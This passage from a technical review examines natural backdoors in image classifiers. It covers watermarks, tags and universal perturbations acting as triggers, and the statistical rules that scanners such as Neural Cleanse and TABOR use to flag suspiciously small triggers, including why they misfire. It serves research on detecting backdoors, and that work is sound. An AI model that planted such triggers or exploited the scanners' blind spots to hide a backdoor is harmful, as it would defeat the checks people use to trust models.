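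This objection matters less for natural triggers than it first seems. Most of these classifiers learned from labels, so a feature that is useful only when learning from labels is enough to explain why they respond. Li and colleagues do, however, undermine the idea that such a pattern captures something essential about cats or kangaroos.

### Patterns that work on every picture

The experiments with relabelled pictures altered each picture separately, whereas a trigger is usually one pattern for many pictures. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) examined such shared patterns, called universal perturbations. Zhang and colleagues gave a network a picture, a perturbation, and the sum of the two, and compared its scores for all classes. With a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the scores for the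 sum closely followed those for the perturbation alone and were almost unrelated to those for the picture. They conclude that the perturbation carries the features and the picture acts as noise. A perturbation computed for one picture gave the opposite result and acted like noise when the network received it alone.

Zhang and colleagues computed targeted universal perturbations from unrelated pictures, and these worked about as well as the best ones made with the original training data. This supports their view that the pictures are only noise, since in that case it shouldn't matter which ones the search uses. It is better support than their comparison of scores, which they illustrate mainly with one picture and one target class.

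Universal perturbations are closer to visible features, such as the junco's eye and beak, than to hidden noise. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found recognisable pieces of the target class in these perturbations, including birds, dog and cat heads and the outlines of cars. They also tested random squares of the perturbations on their own, and the squares with the highest ASR were the ones in which a person could best recognise the target. Universal perturbations kept part of their effect when shifted sideways or up and down, while perturbations made for one picture fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

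Yet when Park and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment on a ten-class version of ImageNet, universal perturbations did much worse. Networks trained on them got 23.2% of normal test pictures right, compared with 74.5% for perturbations made separately for each picture. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks. Accuracy fell as each perturbation had to work on more pictures, from 57.4% with 8 pictures at a time to 21.8% with 32. This requirement seems to limit the search to a few strong features and exclude most of the subtle ones. The 2019 argument therefore applies only partly to universal triggers.

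### What transfer establishes

A trigger that works on separately trained models must exploit something they share, so it cannot come from one model's random starting weights or from tampering with that model alone. Transfer can therefore also serve as a check on a suspicious trigger. But the convolutional CIFAR-10 models share their training pictures, labels, task and general design, and transfer between them isn't enough to tell which of these matters.

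A failed transfer is even weaker evidence because, as Engstrom and colleagues note, some useful features may be learnable only by certain architectures. The ResNet-50 triggers that failed on the transformer could be features of this kind.

Transfer does not identify the feature either. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of non-robust feature. Some respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur with visible features of the class. Others respond to artifacts of the data set that are independent of any robust feature. Both kinds predict the label in the training data, so both could transfer. The blue in the patches may go with how the target class really looks, or it may be an accident of the backgrounds in CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues suspect "low-level spurious features", but they did not trace the blue to anything in the training pictures.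 To do that, someone would have to change the suspected feature in those pictures, retrain the network and see whether a new search still returns blue patches.

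## When does a flaw in the training data act as an unintended backdoor?

A mark that appears mostly in the training pictures of one class, such as a watermark or a photographer's tag, acts as an unintended backdoor when it affects the prediction more than the object in the picture does. Such a mark is a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. Researchers have tested a few suspicious marks by pasting them onto other pictures, or cutting them out, and checking whether the predictions changed. Marks do sometimes outweigh the object, although the best-measured one, a watermark on pictures of cartons, is a much weaker trigger than the optimised patches that work on clean ImageNet models.

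### How a mark outvotes the object

If a tag appears on many horse pictures and few others, a classifier makes fewer training errors by treating the tag as evidence for "horse". Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car then adds the same evidence. An attacker who plants a trigger like the yellow square on stop signs has to change labels to create this association, but here the photographs already contain it, and all the labels can be correct.

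Whether the predicted label changes depends on what else is in the picture. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works this out for a simplified classifier with two classes. Each picture has a core feature, which stands for the object itself and agrees with the label with probability $p$. It also has several shortcuts, and shortcut $j$ agrees with the label with probability $\rho_j$. Given the label, all of these are independent. A linear classifier fitted by logistic regression to unlimited data then gives the core and each shortcut these amounts of influence:

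$$s_c=\log\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_j=\log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$$

Suppose somebody replaces the shortcuts in a set $F$ with those of the other class and leaves the object alone. The classifier still gives the right answer exactly when

$$s_c+\sum_{j\notin F}s_j-\sum_{j\in F}s_j>0$$

For example, suppose the object agrees with the label 98% of the time ($s_c\approx 3.9$) and two shortcuts each agree 95% of the time ($s_j\approx 2.9$ each). Replacing one shortcut leaves a total of 3.9, so the answer is still right, but replacing both gives −2.0, which makes it wrong. A single shortcut that agreed 99% of the time would have an influence of 4.6, enough to change the answer alone. In this model, a lone shortcut becomes a trigger once it predicts the label more reliably than the object does.

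A sufficiently conspicuous mark can override the object even if the object predicts the label perfectly. When the object and the shortcuts both always agree with the label in training, gradient descent still uses the shortcuts, and each feature's influence depends on its magnitude rather than its reliability.

In Alavi's simulations with 100,000 samples, the rule disagreed with the fitted classifier in only 0.39% of 7,680 comparisons. This confirms the algebra for data that follow the model, but deep networks are not linear. Alavi also trained a ResNet-18 to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, with four artificial shortcuts that included a corner patch and a colour tint. In this network, too, two shortcuts together could override the object even though neither changed a prediction alone. Testing suspicious marks one at a time would miss such a pair.

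### Tags on horses

About one fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, carry a source tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the tags are there because a program gathered the pictures from the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a copyright watermark.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on this collection. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local details of a picture without a deep network. The other was a neural network pre-trained on other pictures. Both did well on the test pictures. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher-vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the network's score hardly changed. When they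 pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

The same flaw in the same image collection produced a trigger in one classifier and apparently none in the other. The main text demonstrates inserting the trigger on a single car, which shows that the trigger exists but doesn't give an attack success rate. The network had a different weakness, because it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that makes pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Its output changed strongly when Lapuschkin and colleagues padded the pictures differently.

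A mark can affect a classifier's answer even when only a small share of a class's pictures carry it. Two later experiments added watermarks to ImageNet pictures to imitate the horse tags. In *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024), researchers watermarked 10% of the horse pictures and trained a classifier to separate horses from zebras. It reached about 95% accuracy, but in one example, altering only the watermark changed its answer from "horse" to "zebra".

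*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) put the watermark on zebras instead and varied the share of marked pictures. When a quarter were marked, accuracy differed by 3.6% between test pictures with and without watermarks. As the share rose further, the difference grew to 50%. At that point the classifier labelled pictures by the watermark alone, "zebra" if it was there and "horse" if it was not. The small effect at a quarter is consistent with the earlier neural network, which was trained with tags on a fifth of its horse pictures and mostly did not rely on them. But the tasks and marks differed, so these results don't establish a general threshold.

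### Watermarks on cartons

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest measurement on a mark that nobody planted. In ImageNet's training set, many pictures of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. No carton picture in the validation set has one. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% accuracy over all classes.

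Li and colleagues added a transparent watermark to the centre of each of the 50,000 validation images and compared 19 models' predictions for the watermarked images with those for the originals. The table shows six of the models, with all changes in percentage points. All but the two CLIP models were trained on ImageNet.

| Model | Accuracy, all classes | Probability of "carton", all classes | Accuracy on cartons |
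|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.7 | +7.56 | +40 |
| RegNet (RG-32gf) | −14.1 | +3.74 | +32 |
| ViT-B/32, a transformer | −8.7 | +1.20 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16, a larger transformer | −6.2 | +0.82 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on OpenAI's WIT pictures | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, trained on LAION-2B | −3.6 | +0.03 | +16 |
| Average of all 19 models | −10.7 | +1.74 | +26.7 |

With the watermark, ResNet-50 recognised 88% of the cartons instead of 48%, so the mark is strong evidence for "carton" when a carton is present. It is a weak trigger on pictures of other things, where it raised the probability of "carton" roughly a hundredfold, from 0.07% to about 7.6%. This effect is small compared with that of the optimised patch that made a clean VGG16 assign almost all of these pictures to one class. In the two CLIP models, the probability of "carton" barely rose, although accuracy over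 all classes still fell by about four points.

In the ResNet-50 row, accuracy fell by 26.7 points while "carton" gained fewer than eight, so most of the new errors seem to have gone to other classes. The watermark may hide part of the object, or it may also raise the scores of other classes. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) provide evidence for the second explanation in *Mark My Words*. They inserted random strings of seven characters at random places in 998 ImageNet pictures, using Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and Arabic numerals, and ran 20 ImageNet models on them. They measured how well each class's score separated the marked pictures from the unmarked ones.

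Chinese characters gave much better separation than the other three scripts. Besides "carton", classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" reacted to them, and in some networks many more did, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes in GoogLeNet. The other scripts mostly affected classes related to text, such as "web site" and "book jacket", which is reasonable. Covering part of the picture can't explain why the script matters so much. A class's score can rise reliably without ever becoming the highest, so we can't infer much from these figures about how often the predicted label changed.

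The models in both experiments apparently respond to the look of Chinese text in general, so a trigger may not have to match the mark in the training pictures exactly. Li and colleagues inserted the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeatedly, which carton factories would have no reason to print on their photographs, and Bykov and colleagues used random strings.

Li and colleagues found that methods for reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut often increased its reliance on another. Under the additive rule, this can happen because a shortcut that agrees with the true class helps offset the effect of a misleading mark, and a model retrained to ignore that shortcut loses the offset.

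### Weaker evidence from skin photographs and web pictures

Skin photographs are a natural place to look for such marks, because clinics draw on the skin and use different equipment. *ICON decomposition* (2026) fine-tuned ten VGG-16 networks on skin-lesion photographs with a synthetic feature tied to melanoma at strengths from 0 to 90, and the networks' reliance on the feature varied with that strength. This repeats the zebra result in a medical setting, though the researchers again planted the mark.

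*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examines skin markings that were already present in clinical images. Dermatologists often draw on the skin in blue or purple to show where to take a biopsy, so the markings tend to accompany suspicious lesions. The researchers added similar markings to computer-generated images of plain skin and report that this confirmed the markings act as a shortcut to "malignant". Because these images contain no lesion, the test isolates the effect of the marking well. However, it does not establish how often a marking would override the appearance of a harmless lesion, which is what matters for a trigger.

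In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) identified 322 misleading features in 233 ImageNet classes. For 100 of these features, they collected 75 real photographs each that show the feature without the object. Classifiers labelled pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird", even when bees, which have their own ImageNet class, were sitting on the feeder. The researchers didn't add feeders to pictures or remove them, so other things in the photographs might have contributed. The collection shows that such failures are easy to find in ordinary photographs. However, it includes only photographs to which at least two of four classifiers already gave the wrong class, so the share of misclassified pictures in it can't be compared with an ASR.

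### Objects that become triggers only after relabelling

Co-occurrence alone does not make a flaw in the training data act as a backdoor. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) use "natural backdoor" for everyday objects in existing photographs that an attacker could turn into triggers without taking or editing any pictures. They do not use the term for behaviour in a clean model.

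One method for finding natural triggers starts with datasets whose labels list every object in a photograph. It builds a network of object classes in which each link counts the pictures that contain both objects. A good candidate for the trigger has strong links to many classes. From those classes, the method keeps a set that seldom appear together, so that the model won't confuse the trigger with another object that often appears alongside it. In Open Images, for instance, jeans appear with guitars, motorcycles, high heels and skateboards. The attacker changes the labels of the pictures that contain jeans to a target class.

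Wenger and colleagues trained models with about ten classes on such data, where relabelled pictures made up a fifth of the training set. Averaged over three trigger objects from Open Images, the models assigned 68% of the pictures with the trigger to the target class and classified 72% of the ordinary pictures correctly. Models trained without the relabelling assigned 0% of the trigger pictures to the target class and classified 79% of the ordinary pictures correctly.

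The zero does not show that co-occurring objects are harmless in clean models, because the selection favours objects that appear with many classes, whereas a shortcut needs a mark that appears mostly with one. Jeans that appear with guitars, motorcycles and scarves are weak evidence for any particular label. The objects in these datasets can serve as backdoor triggers, but only once the labels are changed.

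### A score for attributes that nobody can paste

Some regularities in training pictures are ordinary parts of the scene rather than marks. In the TrojAI final report, Reese and colleagues give the example of a satellite image classifier that has learned to associate soccer fields with schoolyards. It might then mistake a military base with a soccer field for a school, and an adversary could build a soccer field to cause this mistake. The report also proposes a score for finding such weaknesses in a clean model, including ones that involve the time of day or the weather.

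Let $Y$ be the true class of a picture, and let $M$ be 1 if the model gets the picture wrong and 0 if it gets it right. An attribute $Z_i$, such as cloud cover, has values $z$ and $z'$. Its average causal effect on errors within class $y$ is

$$\mathrm{ACE}_i=r_y(z)-r_y(z')\qquad\text{where}\qquad r_y(v)=\Pr\big(M=1\mid do(Z_i=v),\ Y=y\big)$$

Here $r_y(v)$ is the model's error rate on class $y$ when the attribute has the value $v$, and $do(Z_i=v)$ means setting the attribute to $v$ while leaving everything else as it would have been. An effect of 0.1 would mean that changing the attribute from $z'$ to $z$ makes the model misclassify ten more of every hundred pictures in that class. Because the class stays fixed, the effect can't come from, for example, schools being more common in cloudy places.

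Nobody can set the hour at which a satellite took an existing picture. Reese and colleagues therefore assume that the attributes are independent of the class and of one another. Under this assumption, $do(Z_i=z)$ gives the same result as selecting the pictures that happen to have $Z_i=z$, and the effect is just a difference between two error rates. To allow for chance, they turn it into a two-sample z-score:

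$$S_i=\frac{e-e'}{\sqrt{e^*(1-e^*)\left(\frac1n+\frac1{n'}\right)}}$$

Here $e$ is the error rate among the class's $n$ pictures with value $z$, and $e'$ is the error rate among its $n'$ pictures with value $z'$. The pooled rate $e^*$ is the error rate across both groups. Each group must contain at least five errors and five correct answers. A positive score means the error rate is higher at $z$ than at $z'$.

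Reese and colleagues tried this on a vision transformer they had fine-tuned on Functional Map of the World, a set of over a million satellite pictures in about 60 classes. The transformer classified 67% correctly. They tested map zone, cloud cover, month and hour of day. For the three cyclical attributes (all but cloud cover), they compared the pictures inside a window, such as March to July, with those outside it. They tried many windows and kept the score furthest from zero.

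For military facilities, the hour of day had a score of −14.3, with a window from 8:00 to 9:00. Map zone had a score of −15.5 in the report, with a window from zone 36 to zone 40, roughly the longitudes from 30° to 60° east. The minus sign means that the model made fewer errors inside the window. Although the report's term for the window is "vulnerability", the transformer misclassifies military facilities more often when they are photographed outside those hours. Swapping the groups of images inside and outside the window would make both scores positive without changing the finding.

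These scores are too large to be explained by the search over windows. The search covers 288 windows for the hour of day in each class (24 starting hours times 12 lengths), so some large scores will arise by chance, but even the largest of 100,000 purely random scores would rarely be further than 5 from zero.

A score of −14 does not necessarily mean a large effect. If the error rate is 30% inside a window and 40% outside it, the score is about −3 with 400 pictures in each group and about −15 with 10,000. Because the score depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference, it is a poor substitute for an ASR. It also counts errors of every kind, while a backdoor makes the classifier assign pictures to one particular class.

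The independence assumption is a bigger problem for calling the effect causal. Cloud cover depends on place and month, and the hour when satellites pass may also depend on place. If most pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 show a few countries with easily recognised bases, the score for that hour would include the effect of the countries. Reese and colleagues call the assumption strong but common and suggest that one could check it with enough data. Pasting a watermark onto a picture avoids this problem because nothing else in the picture changes.

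The score was meant to help with false positives. Reese and colleagues suspect that scanners mistake clean models with strong vulnerabilities for backdoored ones. They propose taking each clean model's highest score and comparing it with how often a scanner flags that model. Some of the models would be trained with deliberately exaggerated shortcuts. They leave this test to future work, so the link between the score and false positives is still a hypothesis.

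### Which of these artifacts could a patch scanner find?

The experiments with tags and watermarks started from a known mark, but a scanner has to find an unknown one. We have to infer what it would find from how it searches. Neural Cleanse looks for a single small pattern to apply to all pictures, so it is suited to compact marks that work in a fixed place.

The horse tag, in the lower left corner, is close to an ideal target for Neural Cleanse. So is the carton watermark, since the mask can blend a pattern with the picture and the models respond to many different Chinese characters. But Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on more than 99% of the pictures, and the unaltered watermark works on far fewer. The search would have to exaggerate it, perhaps until it no longer looked like writing. It is unclear whether "carton" would then need an unusually small pattern compared with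 the other 999 classes. A search for a label-specific trigger might be easier, because some classes are more susceptible than others. Li and colleagues show a picture of a pencil sharpener that is classified as a "carton" once the watermark is added.

Shortcuts based on objects, such as jeans or bird feeders, are harder to detect because the objects vary in shape, size and position from picture to picture. When Wenger and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on models with planted object triggers, it flagged the correct target class in only 16% of them. Object shortcuts that nobody planted would presumably be no easier to find.

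A patch usually can't imitate a background. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, an artificial data set in which each picture has a car in the middle, a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow to its right, and a city or country background. In training, the object and the background each match the type of car 95% of the time. A patch on the right could imitate the object, but replacing the background means changing almost everything around the car. If a scanner did find a pattern that large, its size would count as evidence against a backdoor.

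The same goes for lighting, skin tone and the hour of day, which affect most pixels at once. *CAMEO* (2026) lists vignetting, the darkening towards the edges of a photograph, and the tone of the healthy skin around a lesion among the recurring shortcuts in skin-lesion data. Vignetting stays in the same place, but a mask that reproduced it would have to cover all four edges. Searches for colour filters or style changes, like those of Tao and colleagues, suit such shortcuts better than searches for patches.

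Textures may be an exception among shortcuts that fill the whole picture, because a piece of texture fits into a patch. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) examined frequency shortcuts, small sets of a picture's frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. A ResNet-50 trained on ten ImageNet classes had strong frequency shortcuts for airliners, Siamese cats, oxen, zebras and container ships, and these corresponded to recurring textures. A scanner might well return a few stripes for "zebra", even though the shortcut is not confined to one spot.

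## How is a recovered trigger judged too small, and why does the rule misfire?

Every class has some trigger that works, so a scanner needs a rule for deciding when a trigger is suspiciously small. The rule in Neural Cleanse can flag a clean model because of an ordinary difference between its classes.

### The anomaly index

Wang and colleagues take the median $\tilde s$ of the trigger sizes $s_t$ over all classes $t$, and each class's distance from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD), and the anomaly index of a class is

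$$a_t=\frac{|s_t-\tilde s|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD}}$$

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation, because half of all values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. The rule flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Medians are useful here because one very small planted trigger hardly moves them, whereas it would shift an average and inflate a standard deviation.

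Suppose a scanner recovers triggers of sizes 50, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 69, 71 and 75 from a clean model with ten classes. The median is 65 and the MAD is 4.5, so the estimated spread is 1.4826 × 4.5 = 6.67. The class with the trigger of size 50 scores 15/6.67 = 2.25, so the scanner reports a backdoor even though that trigger is only 23% smaller than the median. If the trigger's size were 52, the class would score 1.95 and pass.

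If that class had needed only 30 pixels, the median and MAD would be unchanged and the index would be 5.2. The higher index is much stronger evidence that the class is unusual, but the yes-or-no verdict is the same. The index was above 3 in all six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested.

About 95% of normally distributed values lie within two standard deviations of the centre and about 2.3% lie further below it, so the rule flags about 2.3% of ordinary classes as too small. Wang and colleagues write that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This is wrong because the percentages describe how often ordinary classes are flagged, not the probability that a flagged class is extraordinary, let alone that somebody planted its trigger.

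### More classes, more chances

A model passes as clean only if none of its classes crosses the cut-off. If the recovered trigger sizes in a clean model are independent and normally distributed, with a known mean and standard deviation, the chance that at least one of $K$ classes falls more than two standard deviations below the mean is $1-(1-0.0228)^K$.

| Classes | Chance of at least one flagged class | Average number of flagged classes | Cut-off that would hold the chance at 5% |
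|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 43 | 63% | 1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 23 | 3.9 |

The 21% in the first row roughly matches results in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019). Xiang and colleagues trained 25 clean classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ran four variants of Neural Cleanse on them. Three variants flagged 16%, 24% and 28% of the clean models. The fourth flagged 4%, but it accepted triggers that worked on half the pictures, while the others required 80%. With 25 models, each false positive moves the rate by four points, so the match may be partly luck. Neural Cleanse was also a competitor to Xiang and colleagues' own method, and they had to discard classes for which its search never reached its goal.

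The calculation fits the face recognisers of Wang and colleagues less well. For the backdoored one with 1,283 classes, it predicts about 29 flagged classes, close to the 23 harmless ones that Neural Cleanse flagged. Chance alone could therefore explain those 23 flags, without anything unusual about the people's faces. But Neural Cleanse flagged no classes in the clean version of the same recogniser, or in a clean model with 2,622 classes. That would be almost impossible if trigger sizes were independent and normally distributed. The table is therefore a reason for caution about the cut-off, but it can't be used to predict how many classes will be flagged in a particular model.

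### What real trigger sizes look like

Trigger sizes are not normally distributed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that sizes are never negative and that their distribution is asymmetric, and they cite later work as evidence that the MAD still works in such cases. The MAD does still measure spread, but it pools distances above and below the median, so a cut-off of 2 no longer corresponds to a known error rate. If the larger sizes are widely scattered and the smaller ones are close together, the pooled spread is too wide for the lower side and the rule flags too few classes. This may be what happened in the clean face recognisers. If there is instead a long tail of easily reached classes, which have small triggers, the rule flags too many.

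The lower limit of zero also caps the index at $\tilde s/(1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD})$. If the estimated spread is more than half the median, the rule can't flag any class, not even one with a single-pixel trigger.

The sizes are also not independent. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean TrojAI model with two similar road signs. A small pattern made the model classify the first sign as the second, and a similarly small one did the reverse. A scanner that searches pairs of classes will therefore tend to find small natural triggers two at a time, one in each direction. This concentrates false positives in fewer models than the formula predicts, with more flagged pairs in each.

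With few classes, the MAD is unreliable. In the worked example it depends on the two middle distances, 4 and 5. If the searches for the classes at 60 and 69 had ended at 57 and 72, the MAD would be 6.5, and the class at 50 would score 1.56 and pass, although its trigger hasn't changed. The estimated spread is typically wrong by about a third for ten normally distributed sizes and by about 4% for 1,000, but with 1,000 classes, the number of classes is the bigger problem.

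The rule assumes that the search finds the smallest trigger for each class, but the search often fails to. Shen and colleagues tracked trigger sizes in a backdoored TrojAI model and found that the true target's trigger stayed larger than those of many other classes until the fifth round of optimisation. In a clean model, the search could get stuck on most classes and do well on one, which would then look abnormally easy to reach.

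The number of harmless classes flagged can depend on how the search is run. Wang and colleagues tested the same 1,283-class recogniser with a full search and with one that needed less computation, which stopped early for most classes and finished only for the 100 most promising and 100 random ones. The shorter search flagged 9 harmless classes instead of 23, though the anomaly index barely changed (3.92 instead of 3.91).

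The rule fails when a model has very few classes. With two classes, both trigger sizes are equally far from the median, so the MAD equals that distance. The index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or 0.67, and Neural Cleanse can't flag a two-class model however small the planted trigger is. With three classes whose trigger sizes are 60, 64 and 65, the MAD is 1 and the smallest trigger has an index of 2.7, so being 6% below the median is enough to flag it.

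### A fixed limit on size

A fixed size limit, such as flagging any trigger that covers less than 2% of the picture, would work with any number of classes because it doesn't compare them, but it could still misfire because natural and planted triggers overlap in size. In the six backdoored models of Wang and colleagues, the mask recovered for each target class adds up to between 0.3% and 1.5% of the picture. The natural patch from the clean VGG16 covered 0.9%. A limit loose enough to catch all six backdoors would probably flag that clean model too, although the comparison is rough, since the natural patch worked slightly less often than Neural Cleanse requires.

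A fixed limit also misses large planted triggers. Wang and colleagues could still detect a backdoor in the 1,283-class recogniser when the planted trigger covered 39% of the picture, because harmless classes needed even larger patterns. For road signs, detection failed once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. What counts as small depends on the task, which is a good reason to compare classes instead of using a fixed limit.

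### TABOR's picture of an attacker

In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to remove false alarms by changing what the search looks for. They examined the patterns that inversion found in one clean and one backdoored road-sign classifier. Many of the false ones were scattered over the picture or very large, and some covered the sign itself. Others contained the planted trigger plus extra pixels. TABOR adds a penalty for each of these four faults. For example, it blanks out the trigger area and checks whether the classifier still recognises the picture, in order to penalise patterns that hide the object.

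TABOR then replaces the trigger's size with a score, in which lower values are more suspicious:

$$A=\log\frac{\|F\|_1}{d^2}+\log\frac{s(F)}{d(d-1)}-\log q_{\text{att}}-\log q_{\text{crop}}-\log q_{\text{exp}}$$

Here $F$ marks the trigger's pixels in a $d \times d$ picture, so the first term measures area. The function $s$ counts how often neighbouring pixels differ in $F$, so it is high for a scattered pattern. The remaining terms use three success rates: how often the trigger produces the target class ($q_{\text{att}}$), how often the classifier is right once the trigger area is blank ($q_{\text{crop}}$), and how often the picture's most important features alone give the expected answer ($q_{\text{exp}}$).

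In Guo and colleagues' main comparison, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged a clean road-sign model, and TABOR did not. Wang and colleagues had found no such false positive from Neural Cleanse in their own clean model for the same 43 signs. Opposite results from two clean models are unsurprising if the true false-positive rate is near the 63% in the table, but two models are far too few to measure that rate. Guo and colleagues' main comparison also provides little evidence about TABOR's false-positive rate, because it includes only one clean model for road signs and one for a 50-class subset of ImageNet. In backdoored models, TABOR typically flagged harmless classes along with the target.

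The penalties rely on assumptions about attackers. Guo and colleagues consider only triggers that are geometric shapes or common symbols in a corner of the picture. They argue that real attackers would choose these, but an attacker who knows this can choose something else. Some natural triggers also lack the faults they describe. The patch resembling a junco's eye and beak is compact and sits in a corner, leaving most of the hummingbird visible, so TABOR's penalties would have little effect on it. The final decision still uses the MAD, so the problems with few and many classes remain.

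### P-values that allow for the number of classes

Xiang and colleagues (in the 2019 paper) keep the comparison between classes but replace the fixed cut-off. They look for a faint change added to the picture, and search every ordered pair of victim and target classes, which gives $K(K-1)$ sizes $d$. They work with the reciprocals $r=1/d$, so that a small trigger becomes a large value. Then they calculate how likely a clean model would be to produce a maximum at least as large as the one observed:

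$$p=1-G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

$G(r)$ is the probability that one ordinary pair has a reciprocal of at most $r$. Unlike the cut-off of 2, the exponent accounts for the number of pairs. The scanner reports a backdoor if $p$ is below 0.05. If $G$ is correct, it should report one in 5% of clean models, regardless of the number of classes.

To estimate $G$, they fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values. Ten classes give 90 pairs, and they leave the nine largest reciprocals out of the fit because an attack on one target class could affect up to nine pairs. This precaution is reasonable because, in their experiments, a backdoor planted for one victim class often worked on pictures of other classes too. But the nine largest may also be ordinary, and simply dropping them would make $G$ too narrow, so they fit the distribution on the condition that its values lie below those left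 out.

With a threshold of 0.05, this method flagged none of the 25 clean CIFAR-10 models and at least 92% of the backdoored models in each of three groups. With only 25 clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 11%. All the planted triggers were faint changes, so this comparison didn't test the method on visible patches.

Two later papers vary the calculation. *L-RED* (2020) uses one size per class, excludes only the most extreme size from the fit, and sets the exponent to $K$. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) computes a p-value for each target class with the exponent $K-1$, then corrects the smallest p-value again for the choice among $K$ classes.

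If we use a normal distribution in place of the gamma, the index of 2.25 in the worked example corresponds to a probability of about 1.2% for a single class. Correcting for ten classes raises this to 12%, so the clean model passes. The class at 30 would still get a p-value below one in a million.

However, the correction can miss real backdoors. For 1,283 classes, holding the false-positive rate at 5% under the same assumptions requires a cut-off of about 3.94. The real backdoor in Wang and colleagues' recogniser has an index of 3.91, so it would narrowly go undetected.

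With many classes, the calculation also depends on a part of the curve where there are no data. With ten classes, a single pair gives $p<0.05$ only if about 1 in 1,750 ordinary pairs, or fewer, would be as extreme. With 1,000 classes, the threshold is about 1 in 20 million, but the scan yields only 999,000 sizes.

Most importantly for natural backdoors, a small $p$ means only that one pair doesn't fit the distribution of the others. Xiang and colleagues use it to decide whether somebody attacked the model. But if two classes differ only in a small symbol, as with the blue octagons in TrojAI's clean model #123, the trigger that makes the model mistake one for the other may be far smaller than the triggers for other pairs. That pair would then be a real outlier even though nobody had attacked the model.

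The method corrects for one version of this problem. If a classifier already mistakes some pictures of one class for another, a smaller trigger is enough to cause the remaining mistakes. The method therefore estimates how large a change would account for the existing mistakes and adds it to the trigger's size before computing $p$. The 25 clean models could not show whether this correction prevents false positives, because the uncorrected method made none on them. The correction would also miss two signs that differ by a small symbol but that the classifier never confuses.

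### When there are only two classes

P-values still require enough ordinary trigger sizes to define what is normal, and a two-class model doesn't have them. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) therefore proposes a different statistic, expected transferability. It depends on whether a pattern recovered for one picture also works on others, so a class can be judged without comparing its trigger size to those of other classes. The paper reports that one detection threshold works across different kinds of pictures, attacks and inversion methods, and doesn't require clean reference models from the same task.

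The statistic also suits models with several planted backdoors, which can make small triggers so common that none stands out. But it still leaves unclear whether a trigger was planted or natural, because a natural trigger that works on most pictures also transfers between them. A strong enough natural trigger could in principle raise the statistic in a clean model.

### A size gap in a clean CLIP model

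A more recent comparison shows how easily one can misread a size difference. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, tested scanners on CLIP classifiers that somebody had adapted to a new task by training a small added network. For each of ten datasets they made one clean model and four backdoored ones. They give these results for Neural Cleanse:

| Model, by planted attack | ASR of the recovered trigger | Mask size | Difference from the largest mask among the other classes |
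|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 99.64% | 9,875 | −7,479 |
| BadCLIP | 99.49% | 3,836 | −13,693 |
| Blended | 99.34% | 575 | −19,629 |
| SIBA | 99.52% | 2,861 | −14,296 |
| WaNet | 99.48% | 4,896 | −13,153 |

Only the trigger's size can help distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, because Neural Cleanse adjusts its search until the trigger works. Jindal and colleagues note that it reaches a high ASR for every class, backdoored or not.

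The clean model's gap of 7,479 is not enough to tell whether the class is an outlier. Jindal and colleagues define the difference columns, next to the corresponding table for their own scanner, as the deviation from the maximum among the non-target classes, whereas Neural Cleanse measures from the median. A class can be far below the largest mask without being unusual. In the worked example, the class at 58 is 17 pixels below the largest, yet its index is only 1.05. The clean row therefore shows only that one class needs 43% less area than the hardest one to reach.

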